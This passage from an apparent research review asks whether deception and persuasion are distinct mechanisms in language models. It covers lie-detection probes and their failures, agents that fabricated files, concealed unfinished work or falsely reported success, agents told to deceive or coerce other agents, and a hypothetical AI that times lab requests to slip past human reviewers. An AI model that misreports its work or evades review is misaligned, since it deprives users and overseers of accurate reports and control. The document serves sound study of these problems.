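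Lee and colleagues tried to subtract the shared part. If $b$ is the classifier's list of weights, one for each point in the brain, and $c$ records how activity at each point varies with selfishness in the control game, the corrected weights are

$$b' = b - \frac{c \cdot b}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

The correction removes the selfishness pattern from the classifier's weights, the same operation as removing a direction from a language model's activations. With only two points, removing a selfishness pattern of (1, 0) from weights of (2, 1) would leave (0, 1). The original classifier distinguished lies from merely selfish choices no better than chance. The corrected one did slightly better than chance (AUC 0.533, p = 0.018), and it no longer detected selfishness in the control game.

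A signal more specific to lying seems to exist, but it is very weak in this experiment. It also may not come from a mechanism for lying. For example, it could reflect discomfort about lying, which the subtraction would not remove, and people can lie without feeling that discomfort. Based on this study, a good control for language models would be a situation with the same incentives and nearly the same words, but no opportunity to deceive.

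### Sixteen kinds of deception in four clusters

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, ran the broadest test of whether one detector can recognize every kind of deception. They told Google's Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then gave it a true statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." The researchers then trained linear probes to identify, from the model's activations, which instruction it had received. They excluded the activations for the last five tokens so that the probes couldn't rely on how the statement ended.

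The researchers trained 2,000 such probes, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception in separate conversations. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the pair of instructions accounted for 71.0%.

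They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffs, white lies, forgery and concealment, using a classification from a 1991 book. They tested the probes on ten datasets of conversations, including the MASK stories, an insider-trading scenario and a test on which the model deliberately did badly.

| Probe | Mean AUC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
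| The one probe that did best on a few held-back examples | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are different kinds of deception, and that developers should build a probe for the kind they are worried about. On one set of MASK stories, the general probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Luck doesn't explain all of the gain from using specific probes, although choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results will always raise the average. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

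Their other results suggest fewer divisions. The researchers created new examples of each of the 16 kinds and tested the probes on them. The matching probe ranked in the top three for only 8 kinds. With 16 probes, chance would produce about 3, so the match between probe and kind is real but loose. Many probes also detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well. Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what the probes detect may be a shared signal of deceptive intent.

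The probes' scores also rose and fell together, and the 16 kinds formed four clusters:

- evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies
- bluffs, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure
- betrayal, hoaxes and pretence
- counterfeiting, by itself

Overt lies, partial truths and concealment are in the same cluster, although philosophers and lawyers distinguish them. White lies and forgery are together in another. If Gemma has its own kinds of deception, they don't follow this human classification. But the clusters aren't good evidence for exactly four mechanisms, because an analyst decides where to stop merging clusters, and the average correlation inside the second cluster is only 0.53. The experiment didn't change the activations, so it can't show whether disabling one kind of deception would leave the others intact.

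Probes trained directly on each dataset did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in almost every dataset, but researchers haven't found a single direction that works in all of them.

The instructions are the only difference between the two groups in training, so a probe could react to anything that differs with them. Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect the intention to deceive therefore doesn't follow from the importance of the instructions. In one conversation, a spokesperson for Boeing was supposed to protect the company's reputation but gave a truthful answer about its software. The general probe labelled the answer deceptive, possibly because it didn't fit the instructions.

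### Lying or disobeying?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility. They gave models 15 roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter, and collected 8,916 answers from three models. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it suits the role.

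In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a role prompt, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the role prompt. In the third, the model's reply was either correct or followed the user's instruction, but not both. For example, when a user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the reply is either "(13)", which has the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which has the wrong sum. The table shows the AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

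| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, including cases where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

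The first three probes come from earlier work and the last is new. An AUC near 0 in the final column means that the probe consistently rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. Two of the three earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the third ranked false answers above true ones on other tests. The probe in the first row was built in nearly the same way as Natarajan and colleagues' general probe, so some of the variety they found may come from differences between datasets in how closely truthfulness and obedience are correlated.

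The new probe scored at least 0.900 on every role-play test in all three models, which is good evidence for a single signal that persists across very different settings. But the signal marks statements that the assistant considers false, which is not the same as deception. The probe should flag a wizard's remarks about magic, even though they deceive nobody, and it has no false statement to flag when a chatbot deceives by omitting the fire. The researchers also kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly, so every lie in their data is also factually false. They tested only single questions with yes-or-no answers.

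### Identical words, honest and dishonest

A model that says "I do not know the answer" is lying only if it knows the answer. Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, includes this case among 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced in seven settings. In other settings, models pretend to be human or keep a user's gender secret. In the hardest one, they deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have answered correctly elsewhere.

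In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on three kinds of lie (fabrication, omission and exaggeration) and tested them on four of the benchmark's settings. No single kind of training lie worked best everywhere. In an early layer, for example, probes trained on exaggeration were best at detecting pretended identities, while those trained on omission were best at detecting false denials of knowledge. Training on all three kinds together was never best. The comparisons used 1,000 training examples and no significance tests, so the exact rankings may not mean much.

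In a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, nearly all the probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the false denials, so they consistently rated these lies as more honest than honest answers. A probe trained on false denials scored about 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial as the reverse of an outright fabrication.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. In the Llama version of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Labelling every denial a lie, without looking at the activations, would score 0.916. A probe that happened to treat "I don't know" as a sign of honesty would therefore score far below chance, however the model represented lying. The score also depends on the layer. On Llama, one standard type of probe scored 0.109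 in an early layer and 0.936 in a middle layer.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest answers that both read "I do not know the answer." They tried two kinds of direction. For the persona directions, they took the model's average activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracted the average for honest ones. For the knowledge direction, they used questions instead of characters. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denial after each question and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's.

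| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Level that only 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions on Llama and Mistral, narrowly beat them on Qwen, and failed to beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. On Llama, the persona directions mostly tracked the wording of denials, and when the wording was the same, they did no better than good random directions. The same-wording comparison is still imperfect because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the subjects may differ.

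In these cases, a lie about knowledge seems to combine knowing the answer with writing a denial of knowing it. Each also occurs without the other, the first when a model answers honestly and the second when it honestly admits ignorance. Sycophantic agreement may similarly combine a signal for agreeing with a signal for whether the answer is true.

The persona directions did well on Liars' Bench with the false denials left out, at least on Llama. The best of all the directions contrasted characters who flatter people with characters who don't, none of whom was deceptive. It scored 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the best direction from deceptive characters. By the selectivity test, a direction that detects lies this well without any examples of lying probably isn't specific to lies, which counts against a dedicated signal for deception.

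Al Zami and colleagues also tried steering Llama by pushing its activations towards the deceptive characters in 27 scenarios where it had an unfavourable fact to hide. Average disclosure of the fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pushing along two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also took on the characters' manner of speaking, so the steering may have produced a style associated with secrecy rather than a decision to hide the fact.

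### Agents that misreport their work

An agent that uses software leaves a record of what it did, which makes its reports much easier to check. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting emails. Each task put some pressure on the agent, for example through a failed tool or a message whose sender claimed the authority to overrule the user. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with the record.

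In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label that it couldn't open. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it and reported that the label was on its way. The judge labels this falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but stopped removing others after a notice threatened its future use. It reported the additions but not the unfinished removals, which is concealment. The third category, equivocation, covers evasive or downplaying language about a problem the agent has seen.

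| Model | Misleading reports | Falsification | Concealment | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 90 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 61 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.2% | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% | 44 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.2% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
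| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts allow a small version of the covariation test. Across the nine models, those that falsify more also tend to conceal more, with a correlation of about 0.73 between the two rates. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. GLM 5.3 FlashX is an exception, with 65 cases of falsification and one of concealment. The correlation also isn't adjusted for general capability, and a model that fails at more tasks has more failures to hide. Equivocation is too rare to compare with either.

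The judge assesses what an agent reported and what the record shows it had already seen, but not what it intended, so falsification in this sense is not quite the same as lying. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had deleted a batch of emails when it had deleted none. It may have been misleading the user on purpose, or it may have learned to end every task with a report of success.

Zhang and colleagues also had another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read transcripts of Gemini's work, and they trained probes on GLM's activations. The AUC was 0.979 for falsification and 0.943 for a detector that combined all three types. However, 37 of the 39 misleading transcripts in this test were falsifications, so the combined figure is almost no evidence of how well the probes detect the other two types. The activations also came from the model that read the reports, not from Gemini, which wrote them. The results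 may show that a model can recognize a false report, which doesn't require being able to write one.

### Could a model deceive without any part for deceiving?

All these detectors look for something that deceptive outputs have in common inside a model. In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that there may be nothing of the kind to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

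1. Whether misleading people would help a system reach its goal is a fact about the system's situation. It isn't a property of any particular thought.
2. A capable system has general ways of finding and using helpful facts, such as looking at a problem from another angle or translating it into a form it can already solve.
3. Developers can train the system to avoid thoughts that look deceptive. They can't train away its general methods without making it much less capable.
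4. Those methods can therefore combine into a deceptive plan even though no single step looks deceptive.

He illustrated this with a story whose details he didn't present as realistic. An AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory and notices that long ones cause delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but training has taught the AI to drop any thought about avoiding review. It then translates the problem into an abstract network, as it would for a strategy game, and looks for the quickest route. That route is to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen short requests. By following this plan, the AI gets past the reviewers without having a thought that its training would have blocked.

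The first step assumes that the system has a goal that deception would serve. Smith and colleagues think it is still unclear what drives, if any, today's language models have. The false reports in AgentDecept don't settle the question, because a habit of claiming success would explain many of them.

The second step has better support. Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5 could plan how to give a character a false belief, and this looks much like any other planning problem. Smith and colleagues also give an example of a pattern of behavior without a matching part. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponents can learn to expect them, although the program only searches through possible moves and has no component for discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way, and offer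 the example only to show that such a pattern is possible.

The third and fourth steps depend on what the training, or the detector, is meant to detect. The AI in the story says nothing false, so a probe for known falsehoods would have nothing to detect. A detector designed to detect plans to evade reviewers might do better, because the abstract network still contains the reviewers and how carefully each one checks. Current models also tend to write out their reasoning when they deceive in complicated ways, which gives an observer evidence of deception even if the network has no part for it. Smith and colleagues warn that more capable models may not need to write out their reasoning.

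One objection to Soares is that general methods can serve honesty too. An AI that wanted to be open with its operators as much as it wanted to finish the experiment would use the same ingenuity to notice that a plan was misleading. Soares accepts that the problem may be solvable, but thinks solving it would take a far deeper understanding of the system than developers usually assume. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to give a system the right goals, and neither argument requires deception to have its own mechanism.

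Interventions could test the argument more directly than probes have so far. Researchers could remove the known-falsehood direction from a shop's chatbot, check that it could still plan and write normally, and then give it a reason to avoid paying refunds. If it could no longer tell a customer that a burned parcel was on its way, but instead sent a cheerful list of orders that left the parcel out, it would have needed that direction to lie but not to deceive by omission.

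## Is persuasion a skill of its own, and does it need theory of mind?

A message is persuasive if it changes what its audience thinks or does, by whatever means. A charity collector might get a donation by telling a passer-by something she didn't know, or by making her feel guilty. The word "poison" also groups things by their effect. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen and botulinum toxin paralyses muscles, and the treatment for one does nothing against the other, but both are poisons because they harm the victim. The effect also depends on the victim, since an amount of chocolate that a child enjoys can kill a small dog. A model's persuasiveness could likewise come from several unrelated processes and depend on who is listening.

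Theory of mind is the most obvious process that all persuasion might share, because someone who knows what a listener believes and wants can choose arguments that suit that listener. If persuasion required theory of mind, a model's failure on a theory-of-mind test would be evidence that it persuades poorly.

### Children asking for cake

Psychologists have often studied the link between persuasion and theory of mind in children. In *Nimble negotiators*, Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman (2018) tested theory of mind in 167 children aged 3 to 12 and observed them in unscripted persuasive conversations. Some of the children were deaf or autistic, groups in which theory of mind can develop late. In every group, older children used more of the sophisticated, informative arguments.

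Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022), in *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, report that all earlier studies they reviewed found some relation between theory of mind and persuasion. In their own study, 143 children had to talk a friend's mother into giving them the last slice of a birthday cake. The researchers also tested how well the children understood other people's beliefs and, separately, their emotions. Only the children's understanding of emotions predicted how well they argued.

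The scoring makes this link hard to interpret. A child who said "you are an excellent cook" got more points than one who said there would be no dinner at home, because the compliment is about the mother and her feelings. The experimenter, playing the mother, asked for another argument whatever the child said, so nobody measured which arguments would have won the cake. Barajas and colleagues note that measures of persuasion in this field often measure attention to other people's minds, which makes a correlation with theory of mind much less surprising.

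### A target that responds only to facts

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, measured success directly. They wanted to test what they call planning theory of mind, the ability to work out how to change someone's beliefs or desires so that the person acts differently. Their game, MindGames, has a persuader and a target, and the target must choose among three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them.

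The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target currently prefers C. The target will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C makes models less safe, which it dislikes. But if it also learns everything good about B, it will choose B. The persuader therefore has to disclose the two facts about A and C and withhold two others, and it is not allowed to say anything false.

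The target is a bot that always chooses the best proposal for its assigned values, given what it knows. It truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric has no effect on it. The persuader can see what the bot knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would occasionally win. If it makes $n$ random disclosures, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

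$$\frac{7^n-2\cdot 6^n+5^n}{9^n}$$

The denominator counts every possible sequence of $n$ disclosures, and $7^n$ counts those that avoid both harmful facts. Some of these miss a necessary fact, so the formula subtracts $6^n$ for each of the two necessary facts. It then adds back $5^n$ for the sequences that miss both, because it subtracted them twice. Six disclosures give the highest share of winning sequences, 39,962 out of 531,441, or 7.5%. The researchers used a slightly stricter threshold of 10%.

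The 124 human participants won 29% of the hidden games. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, did 11 percentage points worse, and its score was not significantly above the threshold. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. People did no better when they could see what the bot knew and valued, which is strange if working this out was the hard part. The researchers suspect that many participants struggled to understand the instructions.

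Moore and colleagues attribute the model's failure to how rarely it asked questions. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the bot knew and valued in about 40% of games, while none of the five models tested did so in more than 23%. The researchers infer that people have a causal model of other minds, which they use to work out what they need to find out, and that language models lack one.

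A variant of the game suggests a narrower explanation. On each turn, o1-preview had to choose between disclosing something and asking something. It won 80% of 20 games in which the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, about the same rate as when it could see them. So it could use information about a target's mind, and could collect it when asking was a listed option, but it seldom did so in free conversation.

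### The same game with human targets

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, and then replaced the bot target with people. In the second experiment, human targets played someone with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal for that person. In the third, targets followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

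| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 was no longer behind in the hidden condition and was significantly ahead in the revealed one. It did this while asking few questions, an average of 0.4 in the hidden games of the second experiment, compared with 4.7 against the bot. The researchers calculated that the bot, given the messages o3 sent to people in these games, would have accepted o3's proposal 2% of the time. The people accepted it 51% of the time.

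Persuaders can influence people in several ways that don't work on the bot. People volunteer what they want, so the persuader doesn't have to ask. When two proposals were equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas a person could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People can also change their values. In one conversation, o3 challenged the listener's reasons for wanting tight safety controls by arguing that such controls often hide problems. In the second experiment, human targets almost never made a choice that was worse for them than the bot's would have been, so simple gullibility doesn't explain o3's success there.

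Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion and planning theory of mind can occur separately, but their human experiments are small and noisy. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers discarded half of the completed games in the second experiment and 60% in the third because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated values. They also instructed human targets to listen to the other player. The 7.5% chance level applies to the bot, so nobody knows how often people would have switched after random messages.

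The experiments also leave open whether o3 can persuade without any theory of mind. It scored 65% against the bot, which shows that it can use someone's beliefs and desires to choose what to say. It persuaded people without trying to find out their beliefs and desires, but it may still have tracked what they knew as they talked, since models can do this in their activations without writing any reasoning. The researchers accept that weak planning or memory, rather than a different kind of theory of mind, could explain the failures against the bot. They tested only o3, which dates from April 2025.

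### Changing beliefs without talking

Slater and colleagues built planning tasks from false-belief stories. The model changed what characters believed by moving objects and people, without conversation. A hospital task might require the model to make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. Some tasks combined up to three such goals, or required a character to hold a belief about someone else's belief. The 40 human participants did the same tasks with a click-and-drag display.

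GPT-5's success on about 80% of these tasks is consistent with o3's failure against the bot. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe what they see, so the model never has to find out what anyone thinks or overcome any resistance. The tasks isolate the planning that MindGames also requires, which GPT-5 can evidently do.

The researchers matched each task with questions about a story in which the same beliefs arise. This allows a small projection test of whether a model that can say what people in a situation believe can also bring that situation about. Across the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 82% of the time when it had answered all the matching questions correctly and 73% of the time when it had made a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. A question-and-answer test of theory of mind therefore helped predict how Claude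 would act, but helped very little with GPT-5.

### What makes political conversations persuasive?

MindGames was designed so that theory of mind would matter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instead looked for anything that makes a model more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, averaged 9.4 points.

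| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different further training | 3.5 |
| For open models, a second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person, such as their initial view and reasons | 0.4 |

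Persuasiveness clearly depends on more than general capability. The later version of GPT-4o persuaded people better than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. When a second model picked its replies, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop shifted people's views by about 9 points instead of 6, matching the earlier version of GPT-4o.

The strategies that draw most on understanding the listener worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and another was deep canvassing, a technique from political campaigning. The best predictor of success was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Differences in this number accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own further training. Each extra claim went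 with a gain of about 0.3 points. This fits o3's tendency to disclose many facts and ask few questions.

Claims were also less accurate when models made more of them. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion.

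These results don't rule out a role for theory of mind. Even without a profile, a model could read what the participant wrote and reply to it. Conversations persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't separate the benefit of responding to the person from that of having room for more claims. They also didn't vary the number of claims on its own, since telling a model to use evidence changes other things about its reply.

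### Persuasion, deception and coercion between agents

Evaluators usually list persuasion and deception separately. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two, along with coercion, in the same situations. One AI agent tried to influence another and was instructed to use only one of the three methods. Persuasion meant giving arguments or framings, deception meant introducing false information, and coercion meant threatening and imposing penalties. In three of the settings, the first agent wanted the second to approve a request that a written policy gave it grounds to reject. In a fourth, the two agents negotiated a meeting time.

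| Instruction | Increase in approvals | Won the preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without such an instruction, the agent got its preferred time in only 2.7% of negotiations. Approvals increased partly because the influencing agent could try again after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

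The three instructions clearly have different effects, and the second agent also reacts to them differently. When it refused after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that the threat had no bearing on its decision. When it approved after a threat, it never gave the threat as its reason. It often left false claims unchallenged.

The agents' actions were much less distinct than their instructions. Although the instructions for persuasion prohibited false claims, 57% of the persuasion attempts in the approval settings contained one, as did 42% of the coercion attempts. Leaving out the attempts that broke the instructions hardly changed the estimated effect of persuasion (17.7 points), so honest arguments seem to work as well. But some statements are hard to classify. In code reviews, agents often made claims about how the code would run without any way of knowing,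 and the reviewer repeated them as fact. Whether such a claim is persuasion or deception depends on what the agent believed.

The figure for coercion is low partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time when told to coerce. Among the attempts that followed the instructions, coercion raised approvals by 15 points, though the researchers think this overstates its effect.

Success also depended heavily on the setting and the other agent, and no ranking of models by persuasiveness was consistent across the settings. In a fifth setting, where one research agent tried to draw another towards its preferred direction, the effect ranged from undetectable to more than 62 points, depending on the pair of models. Smith, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model's level of persuasion, deception or coercion in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another.

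### Looking for persuasion in the activations

There seems to be little work on what happens inside a model while it persuades. The closest study is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* by Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025). They trained linear probes on a small Llama model to recognize whether a conversation had persuaded someone, what kind of argument the persuader used, and what personality the listener had. The training examples were invented conversations, about 100 for each category.

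The probe for persuasion success transferred to other conversations. In one set of dialogues written by GPT models, its AUC reached a perfect 1.0 at the second-last turn, where the listener usually gives in. In real conversations between people about donating to charity, it did best around the middle, when listeners tended to say whether they would give. In one conversation where the listener had refused, it wrongly rated persuasion as more likely after the two exchanged pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!"

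However, the Llama model only read transcripts of these conversations between other speakers. The probe therefore detects signs that someone has agreed, which a model could recognize without being able to persuade anyone. Jaipersaud and colleagues chose this setup for convenience and expect probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading.

Researchers could give a model a set of facts about a housing policy and ask it either to explain the policy or to win support for it. If disabling some part of the model made its appeals less effective but left its explanations as clear and accurate as before, that part would be a candidate for a persuasion mechanism. To test the link with theory of mind, researchers could disable the components that the model uses to track beliefs, then measure how many people it still persuades.

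### Does persuasion need to pass the four tests?

On present evidence, persuasion does not fully pass any of the four tests. On covariation, the agents' shifting rankings suggest that scores on different persuasion tasks would agree only loosely. Nobody seems to have looked for a shared mechanism in a model while it was persuading someone, and a single mechanism is unlikely because o3 can persuade in various ways. Persuasion would probably also fail the selectivity test, since the best predictor of success, a supply of relevant claims, is just as useful for teaching or answering questions.

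Findings about persuasion apply to some new cases but not others. The political experiments covered hundreds of issues, and more than a third of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later, so the findings should hold for similar conversations with similar people. They don't carry over to a different kind of listener. For example, o3 was persuasive with people but did poorly with the bot, so a test against the bot alone would have wrongly suggested that it was harmless.

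For some purposes, this doesn't matter. A toxicologist can measure how much of a substance kills a rat without knowing how it kills, and an evaluator can measure how far a model shifts opinion without knowing what happens inside the model. But the toxicologist can't assume that the same dose is safe for dogs. When a category is defined by its outcome, results must at least generalize from the people tested to the people at risk. Representative samples can make this possible without any shared mechanism. Even the political experiments don't fully meet this requirement, because they paid participants, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax.

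How a model persuades people matters more when a developer wants to prevent persuasion, or to conclude that a model can't persuade because it lacks some component skill. A poor score on eliciting other people's beliefs would have been a bad reason to call o3 unpersuasive. Blocking a single means of persuasion may also achieve little. The political experiments suggest that stopping a model from using personal information would reduce its average effect of 9.4 points by no more than about 0.4 points.

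## Do the categories fit the character a model plays better than the network?

Experiments that looked for deception or persuasion in a network's activations have had mixed results. One possible reason is that these words describe the character a model presents in conversation, usually called its persona. A novelist can write a convincing liar without having a part of the brain for lying, and a network might similarly produce a deceptive character without a component for deception.

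### From role play to persona selection

Murray Shanahan and colleagues set out an influential version of this idea in 2023. They suggested interpreting a chatbot's talk of beliefs and goals as role play, as Shevlin explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). An audience can use everyday psychology to predict what Hamlet will do without thinking that Hamlet has a mind.

This helps explain some odd statements. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending-machine business, the model told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A shopkeeper might ordinarily say this, but it makes no sense as a report about software.

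*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) developed the idea into an account of how training works. In one of its examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network needs to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pretraining on many such texts teaches the network to portray many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute them to David.

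If they are right, human categories could fit a model because its characters come largely from human writing. In that writing, people who cheat their customers often lie to them too, so a network that represents both as signs of dishonesty will predict the text better. Marks and colleagues therefore expect the network's activations when the Assistant is deceptive to resemble its activations for deceptive people in the training text.

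They also make a prediction that would test projection. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret. The developer could train it to say that it doesn't know them, or that it can't share them. The first answer is what a liar would say, so training on it should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. But a person who lies to protect an employer's secrets may be honest about everything else, and human writing contains many such people. Deceptiveness may therefore not carry over from one setting to another, even as a character trait.

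### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open models. They asked each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The largest component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. The roles' positions on this component correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models.

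The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for the default Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Part of this axis seems to exist before a model becomes an assistant. When they steered pretrained models towards the Assistant end, the models more often continued "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant, and less often in a religious voice.

They also tried to keep models in character by limiting how far the activations could move from the Assistant end:

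$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed along the axis. If the limit is 5 and the activations are at 2, the formula moves them to 5. If they are above 5, it doesn't change them. In the two models where Lu and colleagues tested this, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous character, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions.

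The character therefore affects what the model does, but the axis doesn't correspond to deception or any other skill on the evaluation lists. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although playing a demon leads to more harmful answers. An AI model helped write the list of roles, and a list with more con artists and honest witnesses might have made deception easier to distinguish. In ordinary conversations, the components that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

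The prompts that assign dangerous characters also show why evaluators can't test only the Assistant. The three models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without such a prompt, and to 65.3% to 88.5% with one. The weights were the same in both cases, so the network already had the knowledge to give harmful answers, and the character affected whether the model used it. Everyday words may therefore describe a persona's tendencies quite well while revealing little about what the network could do in another role.

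### Could labelling behaviour make a category more real?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that some kinds of people change in response to being classified. For example, a psychiatric diagnosis can change how patients see themselves and behave, and doctors may then have to revise their description of the condition. Hacking called this a looping effect, which doesn't occur when chemists classify gold.

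Something similar could happen to "deception" in language models, though this is an argument rather than a finding. Suppose a model's false promises, misleading omissions and flattery come from three separate habits. Graders call all three deceptive, and training penalizes them together. Training could reduce all three by strengthening a single signal that marks a reply as misleading and suppresses it. Disabling that signal would then bring back all three behaviours. They would share a mechanism because people had grouped them under one label in training.

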